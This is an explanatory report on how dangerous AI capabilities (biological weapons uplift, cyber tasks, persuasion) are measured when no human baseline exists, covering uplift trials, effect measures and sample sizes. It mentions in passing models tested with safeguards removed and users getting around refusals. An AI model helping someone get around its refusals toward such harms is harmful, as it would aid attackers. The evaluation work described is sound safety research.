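# Assessing dangerous AI capabilities when there is no baseline for comparison

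## What a baseline does, and how it comes to be missing

Companies that develop advanced AI systems test them for dangerous capabilities, abilities that could enable or cause severe harm, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run similar tests. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the capabilities they test for and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or restrictions. The results help a company decide whether to release a model, and with what protections.

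Most results are reported as a number, which is hard to interpret on its own. If a model answers 60% of the questions on a biology test correctly, the questions may have been easy. A second-year student might do better, or a person with a search engine might find the same answers in an afternoon. A low score can also mislead. Experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of image-based questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, according to Anthropic's May 2025 system card (test report) for its model Claude Opus 4. A score of 30% on that test would look like a failing grade at school, but it is above the experts' average.

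Beating specialists on a test does not by itself make a model dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 piece from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a skill as dangerous when it weakens an existing barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly calls for testers to compare a model's usefulness with that of the most accessible alternative, the internet. Both require a baseline, a reference situation or performance with which to compare a system's result.

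### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Absolute risk is the total level of risk, without comparison to any other situation. Marginal risk is the part that a system adds:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk without it

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. This figure is a marginal risk and does not show how high the risk was before the release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence for estimating the total.

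Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it. It is the closest an experiment can get to measuring marginal risk, but the two are not the same. A trial can show that people write better plans with a model's help, but actual harm also requires materials, practical skill, and someone who wants to carry out the plan. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4 system card that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

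The words "without it" in the formula conceal a choice, since the world without a given system could be any of several worlds:

- Unaided people. The measured performance of a defined group on the same task is the human baseline. For 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic collected answers in 2024 from novices with science or engineering degrees, from people with degrees in the field and from people with doctorates in it, so a single test has three human baselines.
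- People with a search engine. Amazon's safety framework, which Williams and colleagues excerpt, looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search".
- The world of an earlier year. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. This baseline leaves out the AI systems released since then, though not the chatbots that people could already use in 2023.
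- The developer's own previous model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the new model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and concludes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall.
- A competitor's model, which several safety frameworks now admit as a point of comparison.

### The same result in three measures

Take an invented trial. Researchers give two groups of novices a difficult planning task. The control group has a search engine, and 25% of its members succeed. The assisted group has the AI system as well, and 60% succeed. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, define three ways to express such a result. ("Risk" in their terms is simply the probability of the event, here success.)

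The risk difference is 60% minus 25%, or 35 percentage points. The risk ratio is 60 divided by 25, or 2.4. The odds ratio is the assisted group's odds divided by the control group's, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The assisted group has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and the control group has odds of 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, so the odds ratio is 4.5.

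A headline writer could truthfully report a gain of 35 points, a success rate 2.4 times as high, or odds 4.5 times as high. Readers most often misunderstand the last figure. Higgins and colleagues warn that misreading an odds ratio as a risk ratio is common in published work and exaggerates the effect, especially when more than about 20% of people experience the event. This already matters for AI testing. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That would mean about 4.5 times the success rate if 1% of the internet group had succeeded, but about 1.6 times if half of them had.

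The ratio also has a ceiling of 1 divided by the control group's success rate, because no group can do better than 100%. With a control rate of 25%, the ceiling is 4, which an assistant reaches only if every participant using it succeeds. With a control rate of 5%, the same gain of 35 percentage points gives a ratio of 8.

| Control group | Assisted group | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio | Odds ratio |
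|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 35 points | 2.4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 35 points | 8 | 20 | 12.7 |
| 60% | 95% | 35 points | 1.6 | 1.7 | 12.7 |
| 5% | 12% | 7 points | 2.4 | 20 | 2.6 |

Suppose a developer's policy sets its threshold at a fivefold gain. In the trial on the top row, no model could reach that threshold, however capable it was. In the trial on the second row, the model far exceeds it, although it helped the same share of people. We therefore can't interpret a threshold stated as a ratio unless we know the baseline.

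If nobody in the control group succeeds, as may well happen when novices attempt dangerous tasks, the ratio is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each cell of the results table, but the ratio then depends heavily on the size of the trial. If 60% of the assisted group succeed and nobody in the control group does, the adjusted ratio is 13 with ten people in each group and 121 with a hundred.

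Ratios do have one advantage over differences. Several later steps, such as obtaining materials, stand between a good plan and an attack, and nobody knows the odds of getting through them. If those odds are the same with and without the AI system, they cancel out of the ratio, while the difference still depends on them. But a ratio does not give the amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Sharks kill so few people that the rise would be less than one death a year, while for heart attacks it would be a public health disaster. They conclude that a limit on marginal risk should state the increase in absolute terms. Interpreting an absolute increase still requires knowing the starting point. Higgins and colleagues note that a rise of two percentage points may be trivial from 58%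 to 60% and important from 1% to 3%.

Anthropic ran a trial with results very close to the invented ones. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The control group, with basic internet resources, averaged 25%. The group that also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged beforehand that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. If uplift is the ratio of average scores, as in Anthropic's results, no model could have reached 5 times in that trial, because a perfect score of 100% is only 4 times the control group's 25%.

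The control score was uncertain, at 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the assisted score stays at 63% and only the control score varies across that range, the ratio runs from about 1.7, which is comfortably acceptable, to about 5.3, which is clearly alarming. Anthropic judged the measured ratio of 2.53 too close to rule out the need for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and released the model with them as a precaution.

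### How a baseline goes missing

Anthropic at least had a control group in that trial, but in many cases nobody has measured the baseline. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed such a trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. Tests without human participants can also lack a human baseline. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% on SecureBio's "creative biology" questions when the human baseline was still in development. SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%. Anthropic compared the model's result with the 41% scored by its earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7, and treated the small difference as weak evidence that ability had not jumped. That comparison cannot show whether the earlier model was already too capable.

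*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks for reporting human performance only to benchmarks whose makers state the figure and explain how they obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and to offer another comparison point. Published human baselines may also be weak. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points to small convenience samples and missing error margins, and argues that claims of "human-level" ability depend on which people and questions the testers happened to choose.

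Other baselines are missing because measuring them would be illegal, unsafe or too expensive. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed. They use substitutes, such as written plans or laboratory work with harmless organisms, but CSIS notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories, classified networks or real crises. Even laboratory substitutes are demanding. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), staff must watch participants directly throughout, for safety and to collect data, and ethical review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months. The participants will mostly be college students, who may differ considerably from the people considered in a threat assessment.

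Guessing the baseline to save the expense of measuring it is risky. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in a real laboratory, with eight participants and fairly basic protocols. It found no evidence of uplift, but the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well on every task. Although eight people are too few to settle much, anyone who had assumed that novices would almost always fail at lab work without AI would have been badly wrong for those tasks.

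A baseline can also exist but no longer be informative. Anthropic had set its threshold on the virology test at the experts' average of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that threshold by the time the company tested Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. Within about a year, its models had gone from scoring below the experts to scoring comfortably above them. Once every new model passes the threshold, the comparison no longer separates a slightly better model from a much more dangerous one. A model's lead over virologists on a test also doesn't measure uplift, or how much a novice could do with the model's help.

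Finally, it may be impossible to recreate the situation without AI. The best evidence comes from software development. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025 it began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Returning developers now appeared to be 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. METR does not trust these figures, because more developers refused to take part as they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably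 the ones where AI helped most, so the true speedup is likely to be larger.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. It thinks shorter experiments, perhaps with better pay, could recover part of the comparison. A safety trial with fixed tasks would stop people from choosing what to submit, but it would still have to keep its control group away from AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "contamination" for cases where people in the control group pick up the tool informally or receive AI-made material from colleagues, which shrinks the gap between the groups. In a test for dangerous capabilities, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. The opposite error occurs when people who know they lack AI get discouraged and try less hard.

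Some capabilities never had a baseline. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as a system that acts outside human control. When AI creates a risk, the risk without AI is zero, so marginal risk equals absolute risk. Assessors must then still estimate the total risk, and Koessler and colleagues observe that past incidents provide little data for this.

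There are four positions on what to do when a baseline is missing. The first is to recruit a defined group of people and test them without the system, accepting the expense. The second is to compare the system with existing tools, asking only what it adds to a search engine or to models already on the market. The third is to drop the comparison and set an absolute limit on ability or expected harm that no system may exceed, whatever people can do without it. The fourth is to estimate the baseline from risk models and structured expert judgement, and to account for the uncertainty of that estimate when making the decision.

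## The first position: measure what people can do without the system

The most direct response to a missing baseline is to collect one. Researchers can measure a human baseline by giving people the same test as the AI system, or they can run an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the system.

The best argument for this expense is that informed guesses have been poor. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and people with strong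 forecasting records predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Both the researchers and the forecasters overestimated the baseline by a factor of about two to three and expected a large gain that did not appear. In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, the internet group had done better than people expected.

A model's own test scores cannot substitute for testing people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often scored higher on difficult biology problems than novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. A tester who knew only the models' score would have overestimated what those novices could do.

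Unaided human ability changes slowly, so one good baseline can serve for many models. But researchers can collect it only while people are still willing to work without AI, which is a reason to do it soon. METR has already struggled to find software developers willing to work without it.

### Building a human baseline

A fair comparison requires giving people and the model the same test. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, cited in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, lists mismatched test sets as a common fault of human baselines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human cognition, calls for the same tasks, instructions, answer format and access to tools. Testers must also decide whom to test and how many, how much time and pay to offer, and how to score the answers.

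Burnell and colleagues would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of them that a system outperforms. This sample suits their question of how close AI has come to general human ability better than it suits a threat assessment. Testers assessing a threat need participants with the same level of training as the people they worry about, whether those are novices with some scientific training or rogue professionals.

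The choice matters a great deal, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Persuasion could help people run scams and disinformation campaigns. The team, which includes researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 text conversations from 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had a neutral chat instead.

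| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points in every comparison, which made them 2.7 times as persuasive as random online workers but only about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Which figure matters depends on whom a propagandist would otherwise have hired.

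An average can also hide exceptional individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this by estimating each persuader's effect separately. The highest of their 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. This check requires many people and many conversations per person. With a small group, even the average has a wide margin of error, as it did for Anthropic's control group, and halving that margin takes about four times as many people.

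Different time limits can also bias a comparison. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using LLMs beat experts on three of the four biology tests that had expert baselines. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

Comparing AI and people under equal conditions can understate the risk. The AI persuaders wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with a margin from −1.7 to 1.6). The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation, which was about 37 without these limits and 12 with them. A real propagandist would have no reason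 to limit the system, so the unequal comparison is the better guide to the danger.

Pay and preparation affect how hard people try. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study chose the topics, received £30 an hour for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The researchers can therefore answer the complaint that their experts were not trying, which is not possible for many human baselines. Most participants on Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were hourly staff with no reward for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist with a hard question.

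The last decision is how to score the results. Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero on their long virology task whenever it refused to answer. This is a reasonable way to measure what an ordinary user would get, but it understates what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals. A score should also measure something as close as possible to the outcome that matters. Opinion ratings don't directly measure behaviour, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the human persuaders raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

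Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Even if the AI figure were exact, the ratio could be as low as 1.8 or as high as 14. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers', 14.7 pence, is much less uncertain (11.3 to 18.1 pence).

Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. By ratio, the AI then looked almost five times as persuasive as people, although its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The effects on a new donation decision had disappeared after about four and a half months. These results all come from text conversations between strangers who had signed up for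 a study. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the people tested here.

### Running an uplift trial

An uplift trial needs a defined actor and outcome. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes real uplift as raising an untrained person's skills until they can competently perform a complex technical task. This definition implies a pass mark, and Hong and colleagues set one for each of five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. None of the materials was dangerous, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that nobody carried out a hazardous procedure from start to finish.

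They then recruited people who resembled the actor of concern. Participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before an independent statistician assigned them at random to a group. Because both groups were trained, they should differ only in access to the models, not in familiarity with them.

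For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety rules but no techniques. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. LLMs, email and messaging were blocked on the internet group's devices, and members of that group could read online forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 admitted occasionally using AI for help, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

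Two coordinators collected the finished samples and mixed them, so the assessors did not know which group had produced each one. The analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding them could have biased the comparison if struggling participants were more likely to leave one group than the other.

The control group's materials need as much thought as the assisted group's. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a virology design problem, both groups received the published paper that described the method. The control group scored 58% and the LLM group 53%, making this the only one of eight task sets on which LLM access did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper was the reason, since finding it would otherwise have been much of the work.

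Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the AI system does the task alone. If the system alone does as well as the people using it, they may just be passing on its answers. If it does better, as it often did in Zhang and colleagues' study, the participants are not getting everything the system can offer, and more skilful users could achieve a larger uplift than the one measured.

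Vaccaro and colleagues also think researchers running a safety trial should worry more about missing a real effect than about claiming one that isn't there, which reverses the usual priority in research. They therefore ask for a sample large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest gain that would matter. When a trial finds no significant difference, it may simply have been too small to detect one, so they want an equivalence test, in which researchers set limits in advance and check whether the data place the effect inside them.

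Their advice is less convincing when nobody in the control group succeeds. They treat the resulting infinite ratio as a sign that the system has given people an entirely new ability, which calls for the highest scrutiny. But a small trial can produce an infinite ratio by luck. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

### From written plans to laboratory work

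The first prominent trials appeared in early 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams plan biological attacks, with four to six teams in each condition. According to Vaccaro and colleagues' review, plans from teams with an LLM scored 0.94 times as high for viability as plans from teams without one, a difference well within chance. RAND, the research institute that published the study, concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

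OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published about a week later, tested 100 people, some of them biology experts and some students, in four groups of 25. All of them had the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Vaccaro and colleagues put the gain at 1.15 times, again not statistically significant.

OpenAI had to interpret this number without an agreed standard for how large a gain would be dangerous. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift", said the gain was too small to be conclusive, and offered the finding as a starting point for research and community deliberation. Measuring a gain in a trial does not settle how much gain society should accept. Two years later, Hong and colleagues still saw no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

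Both studies were also too small to be reassuring. With about five teams per condition, one unusually good team can shift the average, and a moderate benefit would easily go unnoticed.

Later studies of written and computer-based work found much larger gains. In the AI Security Institute's trial, the odds of successfully writing a virus-recovery protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI, although CSIS points out that the result doesn't cover producing anything with the protocol. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems and reported that LLM access made them "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without LLMs and 28% with them, compared with 22% for experts.

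The gain almost disappeared in the laboratory. Five of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group completed the core sequence, as did four of the 77 in the LLM group. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in growing cells was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant.

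Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the contrast. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, and they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which novices often cannot do. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

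These results are consistent because writing a good protocol and carrying it out are separate barriers, and the models of 2025 seem to have lowered the first much more than the second. A company that tested only written work would overestimate how much the models help a lone novice, but its estimate might be close to correct for a group that already had a trained laboratory worker.

### How many people a trial needs

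Rare successes are hard to compare. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task without AI, and researchers want to detect a doubling to 10%. By the usual convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10, and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The top line comes to (0.730 + 0.312)², or 1.086, and the bottom line to 0.0025. The answer is about 435 people per group, or 870 in all. The number changes sharply with the baseline, even though the gain is a doubling in every row:

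| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 20% | 40% | about 82 |

Researchers need the baseline success rate to decide how large a trial should be, but they run the trial because they don't know that rate. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. Their assumed success rate for growing cells, 53%, was close to the actual 55.3%, but assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected. With the true baseline at 6.6%, they calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the LLM group succeeding. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

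So what did the trial rule out? The ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we apply that range to the internet group's 6.6%, access to LLMs could have cut the completion rate to under 2% or raised it to about 17%. To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two upper limits happen to match, although they describe different things.)

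These intervals make a threefold gain unlikely and a fivefold gain very unlikely, but they are consistent with a doubling, no effect or a small loss. The trial therefore supports a claim that the gain was less than threefold, but not that it was less than twofold. That claim applies only to unspecialised novices using mid-2025 models, on separate tasks and with the materials already in the room. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

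Supporters of trials have good answers to the problem of small samples. Researchers can run a larger pilot first, as Hong and colleagues recommend, or check the overall success rate partway through and recruit more people if it is low. They can also measure progress towards finishing a task. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found a pattern that counting only finished work had hidden. The LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the steps, and the estimated probability that LLMs helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

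Another answer is to look only for large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect of concern. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 80 people per group, even with the 95% chance of detection they ask for, so a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would almost be large enough. With a baseline of 1%, however, detecting a fivefold gain would take about 470 people per group. A trial designed to find a fivefold gain would also probably miss a doubling from 5% to 10%, which would mean fifty more successes if a thousand people attempted something dangerous.

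### The cost of measuring, and human times that nobody measured

Human studies take many hours of laboratory work, and their results take months to publish. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and a trial with 870 people on the same schedule would need about 136,000. The actual trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

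One response is to save human studies for the cases that need them. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes evaluations by human experts as often costly and slow, and instead uses an automated grader to score laboratory protocols from 11 models. This is much cheaper, but it measures the models rather than the people who use them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then using that relationship to predict each new model's uplift. Developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a threshold. The idea is sensible, but there are still few good trials to learn from, and benchmark scores poorly predicted the results in Hong and colleagues' laboratory.

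Evaluators have also saved money by estimating some human results instead of measuring them. METR describes a model's ability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete. This measure has a clear meaning even when a model is far better than people at some things and worse at others. But paying experts to complete very long tasks is expensive. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The AI Security Institute also estimates how long a person would need for its simulated network attack.

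The effect of wrong time estimates depends on whether the error is the same for all tasks. If evaluators guess that every task takes people twice as long as it really does, they will report that every model can complete tasks twice as long as it really can, but they will still get the rate of progress right. If they are wrong only about the longest tasks, they will also get the rate wrong, and the error will grow as models improve and the results depend more on those tasks. CSIS cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months. At that pace, overestimating human times by a factor of two makes a model look a few months more advanced than it is. That error may be tolerable for following a trend, but it is serious when a model is close to a threshold.

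Therefore, the most useful human measurements to pay for are those on the longest tasks. Timing even a few more people on these tasks would show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

### Stand-in tasks and models that outperform experts

Critics can fairly object that every ethical trial uses a stand-in for the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks by features such as the expertise, materials and time they require, so researchers can calculate how similar two tasks are. A safe task would qualify as a stand-in if results on it predicted at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks.

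This would improve on choosing stand-ins by intuition, but a quarter is a low threshold. More importantly, researchers can check the predictions only against other tasks that are safe enough to run, so the final step, from the most realistic safe task to the dangerous one, remains a judgement. Supporters of measurement can reply that a trial can show whether AI weakens a particular barrier without reproducing a whole attack. For example, nobody could have established the contrast between written protocols and laboratory work by argument alone.

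Comparing models with experts is also difficult when models outperform the best available people, as they did on the virology test that Anthropic declared saturated. Such comparisons need tests that can measure performance above expert level. Uplift trials are less vulnerable to this problem because they measure what novices can do.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes one that covers all of humanity. Instead of comparing a model with the average of a small group, it rates each question by how rare it would be for a person to answer it correctly:

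difficulty level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B sets the size of each step. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. The scale covers 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and the researchers estimate B for each kind so that a given level is equally rare in all of them.

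A scale like this would make some statements about risk much clearer than "better than the average expert", which doesn't specify how many people could do a task. In a world of eight billion people, about 80,000 could complete a task at level 5 and 800,000 a task at level 4. An AI system that made a dangerous task one level easier would therefore increase the number of people capable of it tenfold.

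Finding p is difficult because nobody can test a random sample of humanity. The researchers start with results from school assessments such as PISA and from open tests of reasoning. They give an LLM a question, the test-takers' success rate and a description of them, then ask it to predict the success rate for the whole world's population, allowing for age, schooling, language and health. To check the method, they had the LLM use a subgroup's results to predict the full sample's, and the best versions made only small errors.

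That check covers school and reasoning tests for which thousands of results exist. Dangerous skills are much rarer. Perhaps one person in a million could succeed at the tasks that require them, and there may be no data on any of those people. The LLM's estimates for those tasks would have no nearby measurements to correct them. The method could still help with virology questions if researchers first gave them to a broad range of people, from school leavers to specialists, and used the LLM only to fill in the gaps between the groups.

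## The second position: compare the system with tools that already exist

An attacker without access to a new AI system still has a search engine, textbooks, specialist software and older AI models. Supporters of the second position therefore use these tools as the baseline for measuring a system's marginal risk.

Their case starts from how little anyone knows about the total risk. Suppose that some number of people attempt a particular kind of attack each year. A new model then adds this many successful attacks:

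added attacks = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate with existing tools)

Nobody knows how many attacks are attempted, but researchers can test a safe version of the task with and without the model. If the success rates are the same, the model adds no successful attacks, however many attempts there are.

Withholding such a model would not improve safety, and it would prevent some beneficial uses. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that several kinds of safety and security research require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A hospital that has the weights can also run the model on its own computers, without sending patient records to the developer.

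### Six steps from a threat to an estimate

Kapoor and colleagues wrote about open models, whose weights anyone can download. After releasing an open model, a developer can't take it back and usually can't see how people use it. A policy brief by some of the same researchers had suggested comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor and colleagues turned this suggestion into a six-step procedure. One of their examples is the automated search for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that hackers exploit.

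1. Name the threat. Analysts specify the misuse, who would attempt it and what resources they would have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad a category, because finding vulnerabilities and writing malware need separate analyses.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks, and free tools such as Metasploit.
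3. Describe the existing defences. Companies can run the same tools on their own software and fix what they find. Many also pay outsiders to report flaws, and they layer their defences so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search for vulnerabilities with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether those tools used open models.
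5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. It also assumes that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

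Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low. The last assumption in particular needs checking again now that models can complete much longer cyber tasks.

The same procedure gave the opposite answer for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had used Photoshop to make them for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But the work these older tools required had limited how many people made such images, and open models made it much easier. Someone can adapt an image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use that version without any skill in editing pictures. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and pointed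 to several real incidents.

They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk. The study of biological weapons left out four of the six steps, including the assessment of existing risk. These omissions partly explain why the debate about open models is heated. One side could correctly say that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and the other could correctly reply that the information was already online.

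Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own whether open models have increased the risk to society. A developer that cites the lack of evidence as proof that its model is harmless needs the same six steps to support that claim.

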